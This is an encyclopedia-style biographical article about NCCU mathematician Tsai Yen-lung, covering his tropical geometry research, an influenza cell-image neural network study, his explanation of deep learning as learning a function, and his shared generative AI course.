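# Tsai Yen-lung: mathematician and AI teacher at National Chengchi University

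## Mathematical training, research and posts at National Chengchi University

Tsai Yen-lung (蔡炎龍), who publishes in English as Yen-Lung Tsai, is an associate professor in the Department of Mathematical Sciences at National Chengchi University (NCCU), a public university in Taipei. Tsai trained in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, and later wrote about tropical geometry, a branch of the field that uses an unusual arithmetic. Tsai also teaches Python programming, deep learning and generative AI through courses and books whose audience extends well beyond the department. Tsai has also been the university's dean of student affairs since August 2022.

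### Education and early papers

The staff profile at National Chengchi University lists a bachelor's and a master's degree from the department where Tsai now teaches, followed by a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California. *Yen-lung Tsai*, an entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's database of doctorates and advisers, shows that Tsai completed the doctorate at the Irvine campus in 2003 under Ludmil Katzarkov, with a thesis titled *Non-abelian Clemens-Schmid exact sequences*.

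The title refers to the Clemens-Schmid sequence, which in its classical form applies to a family of smooth shapes that depends on a number t and breaks down at t = 0, as the hyperbola xy = t collapses into two crossing lines. The sequence relates the topology of the broken shape to that of its smooth neighbours and to their "monodromy", which is what happens to them when t travels once around zero. It uses algebraic objects in which the order of combination makes no difference. A non-abelian version would use objects in which order matters, such as the group of loops on a surface.

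Tsai worked on this problem for some years. The *List of research outcomes* that MaRDI, a German research-data project, compiles automatically from mathematical databases includes "Non-abelian local invariant cycles" (2007) and a 2010 paper on counterexamples to the non-abelian sequence. It also includes three papers from 2008 to 2010 on meromorphic functions, which are, roughly, ratios of well-behaved functions of a complex variable. One of them generalises Nevanlinna's five-value theorem. Under that theorem, two non-constant meromorphic functions are identical if they take each of five values at exactly the same points. A 2021 paper is about pricing a type of financial option.

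By then Tsai had long been back in Taipei. NCCU gave Tsai a research award for 2007, and by August 2008 Tsai was leading a government-funded project on tropical geometry at the university.

### Tropical geometry

Tropical geometry redefines addition and multiplication. The tropical sum of two numbers is the larger of them, and the tropical product is their ordinary sum, so 2 ⊕ 3 = 3 and 2 ⊙ 3 = 5. (Some mathematicians use the smaller number instead, which gives an equivalent theory.) Tropical arithmetic has no subtraction, since no number k makes max(3, k) equal to 2, but it does have division, which is ordinary subtraction.

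A polynomial in this arithmetic is a maximum of straight lines. For example, x ⊙ x ⊕ 1 ⊙ x ⊕ 0 is max(2x, x + 1, 0) in ordinary notation. The largest term is 0 when x is below −1, x + 1 when x is between −1 and 1, and 2x when x is above 1. The graph therefore has three straight pieces, with slopes 0, 1 and 2, and the corners at x = −1 and x = 1 are the polynomial's roots. They are called roots because the polynomial equals (x ⊕ 1) ⊙ (x ⊕ −1), or max(x, 1) + max(x, −1) in ordinary notation, with one factor for each root as in school algebra. A corner where the slope jumps by 2 counts as a double root.

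Tropical geometry appeals to geometers because it can turn hard questions about curves into questions about angular line drawings. Grigory Mikhalkin, for instance, used it to count plane curves, a problem that had previously required much more elaborate methods. The 2008 project was about how tropical curves intersect, and Tsai (2009), in *熱帶幾何相交理論與熱帶循環之研究* (a report on tropical intersection theory), explained why these intersections need careful treatment. A tropical line is three rays that leave a single point. Two such lines usually cross once, but they can also overlap along a whole ray. One remedy is to shift both lines slightly, find their single crossing point, and follow it as the shift shrinks to zero. Tsai concluded that such work needed a firmer grasp of basic objects such as tropical polynomials, and promised a paper on them.

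That paper is *Working with Tropical Meromorphic Functions of One Variable* (2011), which the *Taiwanese Journal of Mathematics* published in April 2012. Tsai presents it as partly a survey, with an emphasis on techniques for computation. It begins with the problem that different formulas can define the same function. For example, max(2x, x − 1, 0) and max(2x, 0) have the same graph because x − 1 is never the largest term. Tsai's solution is to raise each coefficient as far as possible without changing the graph. In this example, x − 1 becomes x, which just touches the corner at zero. Once a polynomial is in this form, its roots are the differences between neighbouring coefficients. The coefficients of max(2x, x + 1, 0) are 0, 1 and 0, so the differences are 1 − 0 = 1 and 0 − 1 = −1, the two corners found above. This leads to a tropical version of the fundamental theorem of algebra, in which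 a polynomial of degree n splits into n linear factors. Tsai notes that others had already proved this by a different argument.

The paper then turns to functions that have poles as well as roots. A pole is a corner where the slope falls instead of rising. Tsai proves that a finite list of roots and poles, with their multiplicities, determines a tropical function up to a constant that slides the whole graph up or down. The proof follows the graph from the far left. The starting slope is known, and each root raises it and each pole lowers it by a known amount, so only the starting height can vary. For polynomials, this gives a quick way to find the coefficients from the roots. For roots at 1, 2 and 3, the coefficients are the running totals from the largest root down (3, then 3 + 2 = 5, then 5 + 1 = 6), which gives max(3x, 2x + 3, x + 5, 6).

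Tsai also states the result for infinite lists, but that case needs a condition that the 2011 statement omits. If infinitely many roots approach a single point from the right, the slope just beyond that point would have to be infinite, so no such function exists. The finite case is sound, and it is the one other mathematicians took up. *Second Main Theorem in the Tropical Projective Space* (2014) uses a lemma it credits to Tsai, which describes tropical rational functions (differences of two tropical polynomials), and adds an alternative proof.

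A later project dealt with divisors on tropical curves. A divisor here places a whole number on each vertex of a graph. These numbers can be thought of as sums of money, with negative numbers as debts. A vertex may lend one unit along each of its edges, or borrow one unit along each. The divisor's rank is the largest amount that an opponent can take away, from any choice of vertices, while lending and borrowing can still clear every debt. Tsai (2014), in *熱帶曲線上因子之秩的計算* (on computing this rank), showed that if the divisor's total d is not negative, the rank lies between d − g and d, where g is the number of independent loops in the graph. The bound follows quickly from the tropical Riemann-Roch theorem and is tight only when the graph has few loops.

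The report's worked example contains an error. Tsai uses a sharper bound to get a rank of 6 for a divisor with a total of 6 on a curve with one loop. That bound applies only when a companion divisor can be cleared of debt, which is impossible here because the companion's total is −6. Riemann-Roch gives a rank of 5, which is within the general theorem's range, so the theorem still holds.

The project also paid for two weeks in Seoul in August 2014, where Tsai visited the topologist Ki-Heon Yun and attended the International Congress of Mathematicians. Tsai and Yun discussed whether tropical methods could help with monodromy, a theme of Tsai's thesis. After a congress talk on elliptic curves by the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava, Tsai wondered whether these curves have a sensible tropical counterpart, and whether its points would also form a group, so that they could be added together. The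 project's student assistant took up the question in a master's thesis that Tsai supervised. *On Tropical Elliptic Curves* (Huang, 2015) proposed a definition and put a group structure on the points.

Tropical geometry has since been linked to AI. *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Naitzat and Lim, 2018) proved that the functions computed by neural networks with integer weights and rectified linear units, which output max(x, 0), are exactly the tropical rational functions. Tsai had no part in that work, and it is not evidence of how Tsai came to AI.

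### The influenza study

Tsai's own published research with neural networks is more practical. *Differentiation of Cytopathic Effects (CPE) induced by influenza virus infection* (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to recognise influenza in photographs of cells. Tsai is the fifth of six authors, who came from NCCU's mathematics department and National Taiwan University's medical college and hospital.

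Laboratories still grow viruses from patient samples in dishes of living cells. Influenza makes the cells of a standard dog-kidney line shrink, become round and then detach from the dish. A technologist looks for these changes under a microscope, then confirms the virus with an antibody test. The microscope inspection is slow and rather subjective, and the study's aim was to automate it with a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image to detect local patterns.

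The network was small even for its time. It had three convolutional layers, each followed by a step that shrinks the image, then three ordinary layers of 100 units and an output with two options, infected or uninfected. Wang and colleagues trained it from scratch on 601 full-size greyscale photographs (1024 by 1360 pixels), 447 of infected cells and 154 of uninfected ones. They also tried starting from a large network already trained on other images, the usual shortcut for small data sets, but its accuracy was at least 20 points lower.

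The main test used 400 photographs taken 25 hours after infection in a separate experiment. Photographs from one dish resemble each other, so a network tested on the dish it was trained on can score well by memorising it. The network classified 399 of the 400 correctly (99.75%), and its only error was a false alarm. People who judged the same pictures by eye scored 80.25%. They raised no false alarms but missed 79 of the 300 infected images.

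A further 1,190 photographs showed where the method stops working:

| Time after infection | Images | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 415 | 71.80% |
| 28 hours | 400 | 98.25% |
| 40 hours | 375 | 87.46% |

At 16 hours, the network found about 89% of infected samples with the higher dose of virus, but only 18 out of 113 with a dose ten times smaller. Human observers could see no difference at that stage either. The drop at 40 hours probably came from dead cells floating away.

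Some of the paper's other claims deserve more caution than the headline number. The network never mistook any of six other viruses for influenza, but four of the six produced no visible change in these cells, so for those four the test shows little more than that the network recognises healthy-looking cells. The infected photographs were also somewhat easy cases, because the team photographed only areas with visible damage. When the team pooled the original 1,001 images and split them at random into new training and test sets, accuracy was 94.57%, which is still well above the human score and probably a better guide to what a laboratory could expect.

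The study dates from an early stage of applied deep learning, when a team would build a small network for one narrow question and train it on its own pictures. Other researchers in Taiwan, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), soon extended the idea to three kinds of virus in *Detection of Cytopathic Effects Induced by Influenza, Parainfluenza, and Enterovirus*, using ResNet-50, a much deeper off-the-shelf network. Tsai (2020) used the influenza work as a teaching example in *深度學習入門*, a set of slides introducing deep learning. The slides present it as a standard use of convolutional networks, in which the network takes a photograph and outputs "infected" or "uninfected". The example fits Tsai's description of a neural network as a "function-learning machine". The slides also list Tsai as a lecturer at the Taiwan AI Academy, so by October 2020 Tsai was already teaching AI outside NCCU as well.

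### Offices and awards

According to National Chengchi University, Tsai ran the e-learning section of the university's teaching centre from August 2011 to July 2012. Tsai became acting chair of the mathematics department in January 2012 and was chair from March 2012 to July 2013. From February 2015 to January 2019, Tsai directed the career development centre and was associate dean of student affairs, also serving as acting dean during the last six months.

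Tsai became dean in August 2022. The staff profile gives 31 July 2025 as the end of the term, but Tsai evidently stayed on. National Chengchi University's list of senior administrators for 2025-26 still names Tsai as dean, and *國立政治大學第二三六次校務會議紀錄* (2025), the minutes of a university council meeting on 27 October 2025, records Tsai among the senior officers present. Tsai remains an associate professor.

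Most of Tsai's awards are for teaching. The university gave Tsai its teaching excellence award five times, for 2010, 2011, 2012, 2017 and 2020, and the Zhongni Outstanding Teaching Award, named after Confucius, in 2024. The years appear to be academic years, since National Chengchi University's *國立政治大學 106 學年度教學優良教師獲獎人名單* (2019), the official list of winners for 2017-18, includes Tsai but is dated August 2019. Tsai also received awards for advising students in 2013, for an e-learning course in 2015 and for service in 2018. The profile lists only one research award, for 2007.

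## How Tsai explains deep learning as learning a function

In mathematics, a function is a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. Tsai's October 2020 slides, *深度學習入門*, base most of their explanation of deep learning on this idea. Nobody can write down a formula for the function that recognises influenza in a photograph of cells, so the researcher builds a machine with many adjustable numbers and uses examples to set them. Tsai calls the machine a 函數學習機, or "function-learning machine".

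The underlying idea is common in Taiwanese teaching. An article in the popular-mathematics magazine 數理人文, published after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, described machine learning as a search for useful functions. Hung-yi Lee's (2024) slides for a National Taiwan University course, *什麼是生成式人工智慧?*, start from the line y = ax + b. If y must be 5 at x = 4 and −1 at x = 2, then a = 3 and b = −7. Machine learning is a way to find such numbers automatically. Tsai's version is unusual mainly for its unhurried pace. About a hundred slides come before Tsai explains how a network is built, and many of them are about choosing the input and the output.

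### The six steps

Tsai divides an AI project into six steps: ask a question, put it in the form of a function, prepare training data, build the function-learning machine, train it, and predict. Tsai takes a broad sense of "predict" from the economics book *Prediction Machines*, so naming the animal in a photograph counts as a prediction.

An early example is a program that decides whether a blog or social media post has a party-political leaning. The input is always a post and the output "leaning" or "no leaning", but the program can get from one to the other in several ways. In classical AI, an expert supplies the rule. Tsai imagines an expert who has noticed that people who call themselves neutral and objective usually are not, so the program flags any post whose writer claims never to have favoured a party. Anyone can read and check this rule, but it misses partisans who don't make that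 claim and flags people who make it sincerely.

In traditional machine learning, people first turn each post into a list of numbers, perhaps 500 of them. Since 500 may be too many, they compress the list to about ten before training. So people largely decide which features of a post matter. In deep learning, they give the network posts whose labels they already know, and it develops its own features during training.

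Tsai then puts "The End?" on the slide. The answer is no, because the trained network may work badly, and the fault may lie in the question. Perhaps the output should separate posts of the "neutral and objective" type from openly partisan ones, or use more than two categories. This is good practical advice, because people using deep learning don't have to write rules but still have to decide what the output means. They also have to label the training posts, and if the labellers share the expert's suspicion of self-declared neutrals, the network will learn it too.

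A network works with numbers, so the answers need a numerical form. For a classifier with three possible animals, Tsai writes Formosan black bear as (1, 0, 0), pig as (0, 1, 0) and python as (0, 0, 1). This is "one-hot encoding", and it avoids the false suggestion, which labels 1, 2 and 3 would carry, that a pig is halfway between a bear and a python. Given a photograph, the network might output the scores 1.9, 1.1 and 0.2. Softmax turns them into shares of a whole by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

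| Animal | Score | e to that power | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black bear | 1.9 | 6.69 | 61% |
| Pig | 1.1 | 3.00 | 28% |
| Python | 0.2 | 1.22 | 11% |

Tsai reads the result as a 61% chance that the animal is a bear, which slightly overstates what the score means. Softmax produces three percentages for any picture, even one of a bicycle, and only a separate check can establish whether 61% of the photographs that score 61% for bear show bears.

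Tsai asks whether enough past examples exist, often tens of thousands, and whether they can be obtained with reasonable effort. Some of these examples must be kept out of training as test data, to reveal whether the network has overfitted, meaning that it has merely memorised its answers.

The machine consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a number called a bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function such as max(x, 0). Tsai's practical example is a network that reads handwritten digits. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784 numbers, which pass through two layers of 100 neurons and then an output layer of ten, one for each digit. Even this small network has 89,610 weights and biases to set.

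### Training

Once the design is fixed, each choice of parameters, which Tsai writes together as θ, gives one function f_θ. All the possible choices give a "function space", and training is a search through it. The search needs a measure of error, and Tsai uses a common loss function:

L(θ) = ½ Σ ‖yᵢ − f_θ(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is its correct answer, and the sum runs over all the training examples. The loss is zero only if the network gets every example exactly right.

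Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. With a single parameter w, each step replaces w with w − η dL/dw, where dL/dw is the slope of the loss L. If the slope is positive, raising w would raise the loss, so the step lowers w, and if the slope is negative, the step raises w. The learning rate η is a small number that keeps the step from going too far.

For several parameters, Tsai's trick is to pretend that there is only one. The example is

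L = (b₁ + 2w₁ − w₂ − 3)²

with starting values w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and b₁ = 2. The bracket equals 2, so the loss is 4. To find the slope for w₁, Tsai puts in the values of the other two parameters, which leaves 4w₁². Its derivative is 8w₁, or 8 at the starting point. The same method leaves (1 − w₂)² for w₂, with slope −4, and b₁² for b₁, with slope 4. Together these slopes form the gradient (8, −4, 4).

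Tsai's example can be carried one step beyond his set-up with a learning rate of 0.1. The parameters become w₁ = 0.2, w₂ = −0.6 and b₁ = 1.6, the bracket becomes −0.4, and the loss falls by 96%, from 4 to 0.16. The bracket has changed sign, so the step went slightly too far. A learning rate of 1 would raise the loss to 484.

### Text and memory

One example in the deck, which fails at first, is a chatbot that predicts the next character from the current one. In the sentence 今天天氣很好 ("the weather is nice today"), 今 is followed by 天, but 天 is followed first by another 天 and then by 氣. One input has two outputs, so Tsai points out that this is not a function.

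A recurrent neural network (RNN) fixes the example by adding an input. As it reads each character, its neurons produce a list of numbers called the hidden state, which the network takes in along with the next character. The network can then treat "天 after 今" and "天 after 今天" as different inputs, so each can have its own output. In Tsai's smallest case, with two inputs and two recurrent neurons, each neuron becomes an ordinary neuron with four inputs, two from the current data and two from the previous hidden state.

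Training is harder. Tsai unrolls the RNN into a very deep ordinary network with one layer for each moment in time. The effect of an early character on a late error is then a product of many derivatives, and if each were 0.5, twenty of them would multiply to about one millionth. The early characters would hardly affect the training. This is the vanishing gradient problem, and the usual remedy was a variant called long short-term memory (LSTM). An LSTM keeps a separate memory and updates it by the rule

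new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

The forget and input gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes. When the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, the memory stays almost unchanged, so the network can retain information over many steps. RNNs of that period still generated poor text. One slide shows imitation Shakespeare that has named speakers and a solemn tone but makes almost no sense.

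Transformers are now used for this task instead. Tsai (2022), in *【深度學習】06 RNN 實務與 Transformers*, a set of slides for a university course, introduces them by describing a weakness of RNN translators. These systems compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers and produced the translation from that list alone. With "attention", the system can use information from every position in the sentence. It scores each position for relevance to the word it is producing, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions.

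A transformer applies this method within the text and drops the recurrence. The network computes three lists of numbers from the word at each position, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query of one position by the keys of all the others to get the scores, then uses the softmax weights to combine the values. A transformer can process a whole input at once, while an RNN must read it in order. However, every position needs a score against every other, so a text of 1,000 words needs about a million scores in each such operation.

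Tsai also explains why transformers shrink the scores before the softmax, a detail that many introductions skip. Five scores of 3.9, 3.2, 1, 0.3 and 1.1 give weights of 61%, 30%, 3%, 2% and 4%, so nearly all the weight falls on two positions. Dividing the scores by the square root of 5 first gives weights of 40%, 29%, 11%, 8% and 11%. A real transformer divides by the square root of the length of a key.

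The 2022 slides also describe a language problem similar to the weather puzzle. Older language systems gave each word one fixed list of numbers, but 天天 means "every day" in a sentence about drinking coffee and something like "naive" in a sentence about someone's personality. Meaning is not a function of the word alone, so the solution is again to expand the input, here by including the surrounding text. Tsai presents GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, as essentially the half of a transformer that generates text, and lists the GPT models under the heading 唬爛王, roughly "champion bluffers".

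Tsai kept this order in later teaching. National Chengchi University's *生成式AI* (2025), the syllabus for Tsai's autumn course that year, introduces RNNs and transformers together as networks with "memory", in a week titled "Large language models turn out to be this simple". Their memory works differently, since an RNN has to carry forward a summary of what it has processed, whereas a transformer can access the earlier text directly, as long as the text fits within its input limit.

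More context does not fully make next-word prediction a function, because the same text can continue in different ways. A sentence that begins with 今天 ("today") may go on to the weather or to many other subjects, however much earlier text the model remembers. The output therefore has to change as well. In *一堂課搞懂機器學習和深度學習的基本概念*, Lee (2025) describes generative AI as a function from an unfinished sentence to the next token, which is a character or a piece of text. In *一堂課搞懂生成式人工智慧的原理*, Lee (2025) explains more exactly that the model gives every possible token a probability, and one is then drawn at random according to those probabilities. Asked for Taiwan's highest mountain, the model may begin with the name Yushan, with "it is" or with "the answer is". The text varies from one run to the next, but the probabilities for a given input do not. A language model is therefore a function in Tsai's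 sense if its output is the list of probabilities, which softmax produces.

### Baseball and investment funds

Two demonstrations in the 2020 deck apply the method to forecasting. The first predicts how many home runs a baseball player will hit in a season. Tsai's network takes 15 figures for each earlier year, such as age, games played and hits, passes them through one LSTM layer, and outputs one of five ranges: 0–9, 10–19, 20–29, 30–39, and 40 or more.

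The slides show six home-run predictions for 2017, dated that June, when the season was already under way. Five were right. Mike Trout hit 33 home runs, within the predicted 30–39, and Mookie Betts, Jose Altuve, Daniel Murphy and Corey Seager each landed in the predicted 20–29. Kris Bryant hit 29 against a prediction of 30–39, though the network ranked 20–29 second. A person who guessed 20–29 for all six players would also have got five right, missing only Trout.

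A later and much larger test is more informative. Sun, Lin and Tsai (2022), in *Performance Prediction in Major League Baseball by Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, trained five LSTM designs on 9,828 six-year stretches of players' careers. The networks received 21 figures for each of five years and predicted the exact number of home runs in the sixth. The team compared them with ZiPS, a respected public forecasting system, and with linear regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds them up. The average errors, in home runs, were:

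| Method | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| ZiPS | 6.70 | 6.74 |
| Linear regression | 5.21 | 6.70 |
| The five LSTM designs | 5.18–5.78 | 6.14–6.97 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that LSTM beats both the existing system, ZiPS, and the older methods. The evidence that it beats ZiPS is weak, because the ZiPS results cover 449 and 485 players, while the networks' results cover only 184 and 191, all with careers long enough to supply five years of data. Regression was tested on the same players as the networks and was hard to beat. In 2018 only two of the five network designs had a smaller average error than regression, by at most 0.03 home runs. In 2019 three did, the best by more than half a home run. The networks' predictions were within one home run more often than regression's in 2018 (22–24% of the time, against 17%).

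The networks did worst on the players a team would most like to identify. Eight players in the test data hit 40 or more home runs, and all five networks underestimated all eight. Jorge Soler hit 48 in 2019 after never passing 12 in the previous five years, and the networks predicted between 9 and 21. The training method encourages this, because players with similar records go on to have very different seasons, and a network that minimises squared error does best by predicting something near their average. Here too the output is not really a function of the input, and a network that outputs a single number cannot represent the spread.

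In the second demonstration, a program trades exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments traded like shares. Tsai uses it to show how a question can be reframed several times before it works as a function. A function from the date to the closing price does not work because a date carries too little information. A function from recent prices to the best action makes more sense, but there is no training data for it because nobody knows what the best action was. Tsai instead uses a function Q that takes the recent data and a possible action and estimates the resulting profit. The program tries every action in Q and picks the one with the highest estimate.

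Deep Q-learning trains this function by trial and reward. The program at first acts mostly at random. It records each situation, the action it took, the reward and the next situation. The training target for Q is the reward plus a discounted estimate of the best value available from the next situation. If an action earns 2, the best next estimate is 10 and the discount is 0.9, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The early estimates are nearly useless, but they improve as the program trains on real rewards.

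In Tsai's test, the program started with US$20,000, used the last 20 days of data, and could buy or sell 10 or 20 units or do nothing. After a year, it had beaten buying and holding on 17 of 20 funds. Its return averaged 9.5% across the funds, against 5.4% for holding. Three funds accounted for more than 60% of that advantage. On one of them, holding lost 18.09% while the program gained 1.07%.

The slides omit the names of the funds, the year, how they were chosen, and whether the returns include trading costs. Those costs could matter a good deal, since five of the 17 wins were by less than 1.2 percentage points. The demonstration probably comes from Chen Fei-Ting's master's thesis (2017), *卷積深度Q-學習之 ETF 自動交易系統*, which Tsai supervised. Chen used the same method and 20-day window, and let the system trade only once every 20 trading days, partly because of fees. The example is a good lesson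 in how to rephrase a question, but one year of results from 20 unnamed funds is not nearly enough to show that the program can make money.

### What the function view leaves out

Tsai jokingly calls the network's part of the work 暗黑魔法 ("dark magic"). A person asks a good question and prepares the data, and the network works out what the function looks like. But the training data almost never determine a single function, as Tsai's own loss example can be used to show. The formula (b₁ + 2w₁ − w₂ − 3)² is the squared error of one neuron, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b₁, on one training example with input (2, −1) and correct answer 3. A neuron with w₁ = w₂ = 0 and b₁ = 3 fits that example perfectly and outputs 3 for every input. A neuron with w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and b₁ = 0 fits it just as well, but outputs 0 for the input (0, 0). Small gradient steps from Tsai's starting values lead to a third neuron, which outputs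 5/3 for (0, 0).

These neurons all have the same loss, so the result depends on where training starts and how it proceeds. Large networks can fit their training data equally well in vastly more ways, yet they often do well on new examples. The phrase "learning a function" does not explain why, because the explanation involves the training process as much as the function. Test data can show that a network generalises, but only to cases like those in the test, as the influenza network's trouble with earlier photographs showed.

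Describing a network as a function also explains little about what happens between input and output. Tsai does look inside convolutional networks, and clearly explains each filter as a judge who keeps a scoreboard. A three-by-three filter with ones down its middle column gives 3 points to a vertical line and only 1 to a diagonal, so it detects vertical lines. But training chooses the filters, and later layers combine the scores of earlier ones in ways that are rarely so easy to describe. A task may involve many neurons, each of which may also take part in several unrelated tasks. Two networks can agree on nearly every input and still compute their answers differently. Someone who wants to know why a network labelled a particular post partisan would have to study its internal computation, because the list of inputs and outputs does not contain it.

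## Courses, books and public statements on generative AI

Tsai has lectured at the Taiwan AI Academy, a school that trains working professionals. By October 2020, Tsai had recorded two open online courses for NCCU, one on Python and one on deep learning. Tsai has also taught a course on mathematical software at the university.

### Python for beginners

The 2020 slides even include the installation commands. For students who use their own computers, Tsai recommends the complete version of Anaconda, a large bundle of Python tools, and admits that experts dislike it. Students can also use Google Colab, which runs Python in a web browser.

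After that, the network that reads handwritten digits takes only a few lines of code. The student adds the layers, chooses a loss function and a learning rate, and starts the training. The student also sets the batch size, which is the number of examples the program uses for each adjustment of the parameters, and the number of epochs, which is how many times it goes through the whole training set. With the standard set of 60,000 digits and batches of 100, the program makes 600 adjustments per epoch. The software works out the derivatives, so a student can train a network before understanding the calculus.

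Tsai, Chi and Chen (2020) wrote *少年Py的大冒險* ("Young Py's Great Adventure") for people at an even earlier stage. They recommend Python because it lets programmers spend their time on the problem instead of on learning the language. The book has 50 applications in three parts, on the basics of Python, data analysis and machine learning. Its story follows the "hero's journey" of departure, adventure and return, which the mythologist Joseph Campbell found in tales from many cultures. The reader is the hero, called by a wise figure to the kingdom of Python. The story fits the course only loosely, since Campbell's hero faces the worst trials before he returns home, while the reader doesn't reach the hard material, machine learning, until the last part.

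By October 2020 Tsai had also co-written *人工智慧導論*, an introduction to AI. A later volume about Young Py covers deep learning.

### From text to images: the 2023 talk

On 14 March 2023, hours before OpenAI released GPT-4, Tsai was due to give a one-hour talk at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University. The abstract in the applied mathematics department's announcement, *Generative AI* (2023), starts with recurrent neural networks and goes on to transformers, the GPT models and ChatGPT. The second half, on images, covers autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models.

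Tsai explains AI as learning a function, but this is hard to apply to image generation, where the output is a picture and the input isn't obvious. Tsai's 2020 slides illustrate the same problem with a program that composes short tunes. Its input, which Tsai calls "inspiration", is a list of random numbers. This defines the function's input and output but leaves no training data, because nobody can say which tune is correct for a given list.

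A GAN uses the scores from a second network, the discriminator, in place of the missing correct answers. The generator turns random numbers into a tune, and the discriminator scores how closely a tune resembles the real ones. Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator learns to give real tunes a score near 1 and generated tunes a score near 0, and then the generator's parameters are adjusted to raise the score of its own tunes.

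An autoencoder has a different solution, which Tsai admits looks strange at first. It uses the input itself as the correct output. This works because the network has a narrow layer in the middle. If a picture of 784 numbers has to pass through a layer of ten neurons, those neurons' ten values must hold a compressed description of it. The first half of the network, the encoder, produces the description, and the second half, the decoder, turns it back into a picture. Giving the decoder ten new numbers produces a new picture.

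With an ordinary autoencoder this often produces rubbish, because the decoder has only practised on the descriptions of its training pictures. The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to fix this. For each number in the description, the encoder gives an average μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives

z = μ + σε

where ε is a fresh random number each time. If μ is 2 and σ is 0.5, the decoder may see 1.7 on one occasion and 2.4 on another, and has to produce roughly the same picture from both. Similar descriptions therefore come to give similar pictures. Training also pulls the descriptions towards one standard bell curve, so a description drawn at random from that curve is likely to land somewhere the decoder can handle.

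Diffusion models come last in the abstract and fit Tsai's scheme best. A program adds random noise to real pictures and trains a network to take a noisy picture as input and output the noise that was added. Because the program made the noise itself, it can generate any number of correct answers for training. To create a picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps.

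Tsai's view of GANs has changed with the field. The 2020 slides include a 2016 remark by Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, that adversarial training was the most important recent development in deep learning. By 2025 Tsai was telling students that GANs had once been very popular and explaining why they were "temporarily" out of the mainstream. The usual reasons are that the two networks are hard to keep in balance and that a generator can do well by repeating a few convincing pictures.

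### The course shared by universities

From February 2025, Tsai taught much the same material over 16 weeks to students at universities across Taiwan. The course, "Generative AI: Text and Image Synthesis Principles and Practice", belongs to TAICA, an alliance whose members share AI courses with support from the Ministry of Education.

Tsai lectures live for three hours every Tuesday afternoon, in a Facebook group run by NCCU's mathematics department. Students elsewhere enrol at their own university, where a local co-teacher finds assistants and grades all the work. National Chengchi University's plan for spring 2025 and its revised plan of July 2025, for the autumn, show how quickly the arrangements changed:

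| | Spring 2025 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned places | about 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Places reserved for NCCU | 500 | 500 |
| Students per assistant | 25 | 30 |
| Level | master's, with undergraduates at NCCU | undergraduate and graduate |
| Weeks on VAEs, diffusion and image tools | 5 | 3 |
| Software for building agents | AutoGen | AISuite |

These are planned places, and the number of students who took the course may have been quite different. If all 2,000 places outside NCCU had been filled in the autumn, the other universities would have needed about 67 assistants in total.

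Under the spring plan, co-teachers should know the basic ideas of deep learning and preferably have taught something similar. Under the July plan, they do not need to know Python or generative AI well, because by then the whole spring course was on YouTube, along with a full set of slides. They also don't have to follow the live lectures, and students may watch at other times if their university allows it. A co-teacher's university must credit at least half the course's teaching hours, and more if the co-teacher holds extra classes. These terms make it much easier for a small university to join, but they also leave the marking to co-teachers who may know little more than the students.

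That could matter because of the course's rule on using AI. Homework counts for 75% of the grade, the final project for 20% and participation for 5%, although each university may set its own scheme. Tsai encourages students to use language models, but homework that a model could produce from a single prompt gets at most 3 points out of 10. A student who did all the homework that way, with full marks for everything else, would end up with 47.5 out of 100 before any extra credit. The usual undergraduate pass mark in Taiwan is 60. (The plan isn't quite consistent here, since elsewhere it treats handing in such work as plagiarism and unacceptable.)

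The rule is sensible and much easier to defend than a ban, but the standard rises whenever the models improve. A chatbot that took a student an evening of prompting in February 2025 may take one prompt with a later model, and the same homework is then worth 3 points. Graders have to know what current models can do to apply the rule fairly, but according to the July plan, co-teachers don't need that knowledge.

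For the final project, each student builds an application of generative AI. Presenting them all live would take 125 hours, with 2,500 talks of three minutes each, so in the autumn plan the selected students record a video of up to five minutes. They show it on Gather.town, a website where visitors move small figures around a map and can watch the videos they find. Co-teachers may ask their students, for example, to watch ten projects from other universities, choose the best three and explain the choice. During the term, up to five students a week can also earn extra credit by giving a five-minute "lightning talk".

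Costs for students are low. The free version of Colab should be enough for the homework, and every student signs up for a free account with Groq, a company that runs language models online. Tsai suggests, but does not require, buying about US$5 of OpenAI credit.

### What the students build

The course spends four weeks on neural networks, GANs and language models and a fifth on the mathematics of transformers. After that, students mostly build things. They program a chatbot, then a system for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which lets a language model answer from documents that were not in its training data. The system splits the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, finds the passages whose numbers are most similar, and adds those passages to the prompt. Suppose the question becomes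 (1, 0) and two passages become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives scores of 0.9 and 0.2, so the model gets the first passage. If the search picks the wrong passage, the model may still write a fluent answer from it. In the spring course, a guest speaker from industry discussed the uses and problems of RAG in finance.

The next step is an AI agent. A language model chooses an action, such as a web search, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses the next action. In spring the students used AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for agents that work together. By autumn Tsai had switched to AISuite, a library that lets the same code call models from different companies, and was also using it for the chatbot. The autumn students also compare several standard agent designs.

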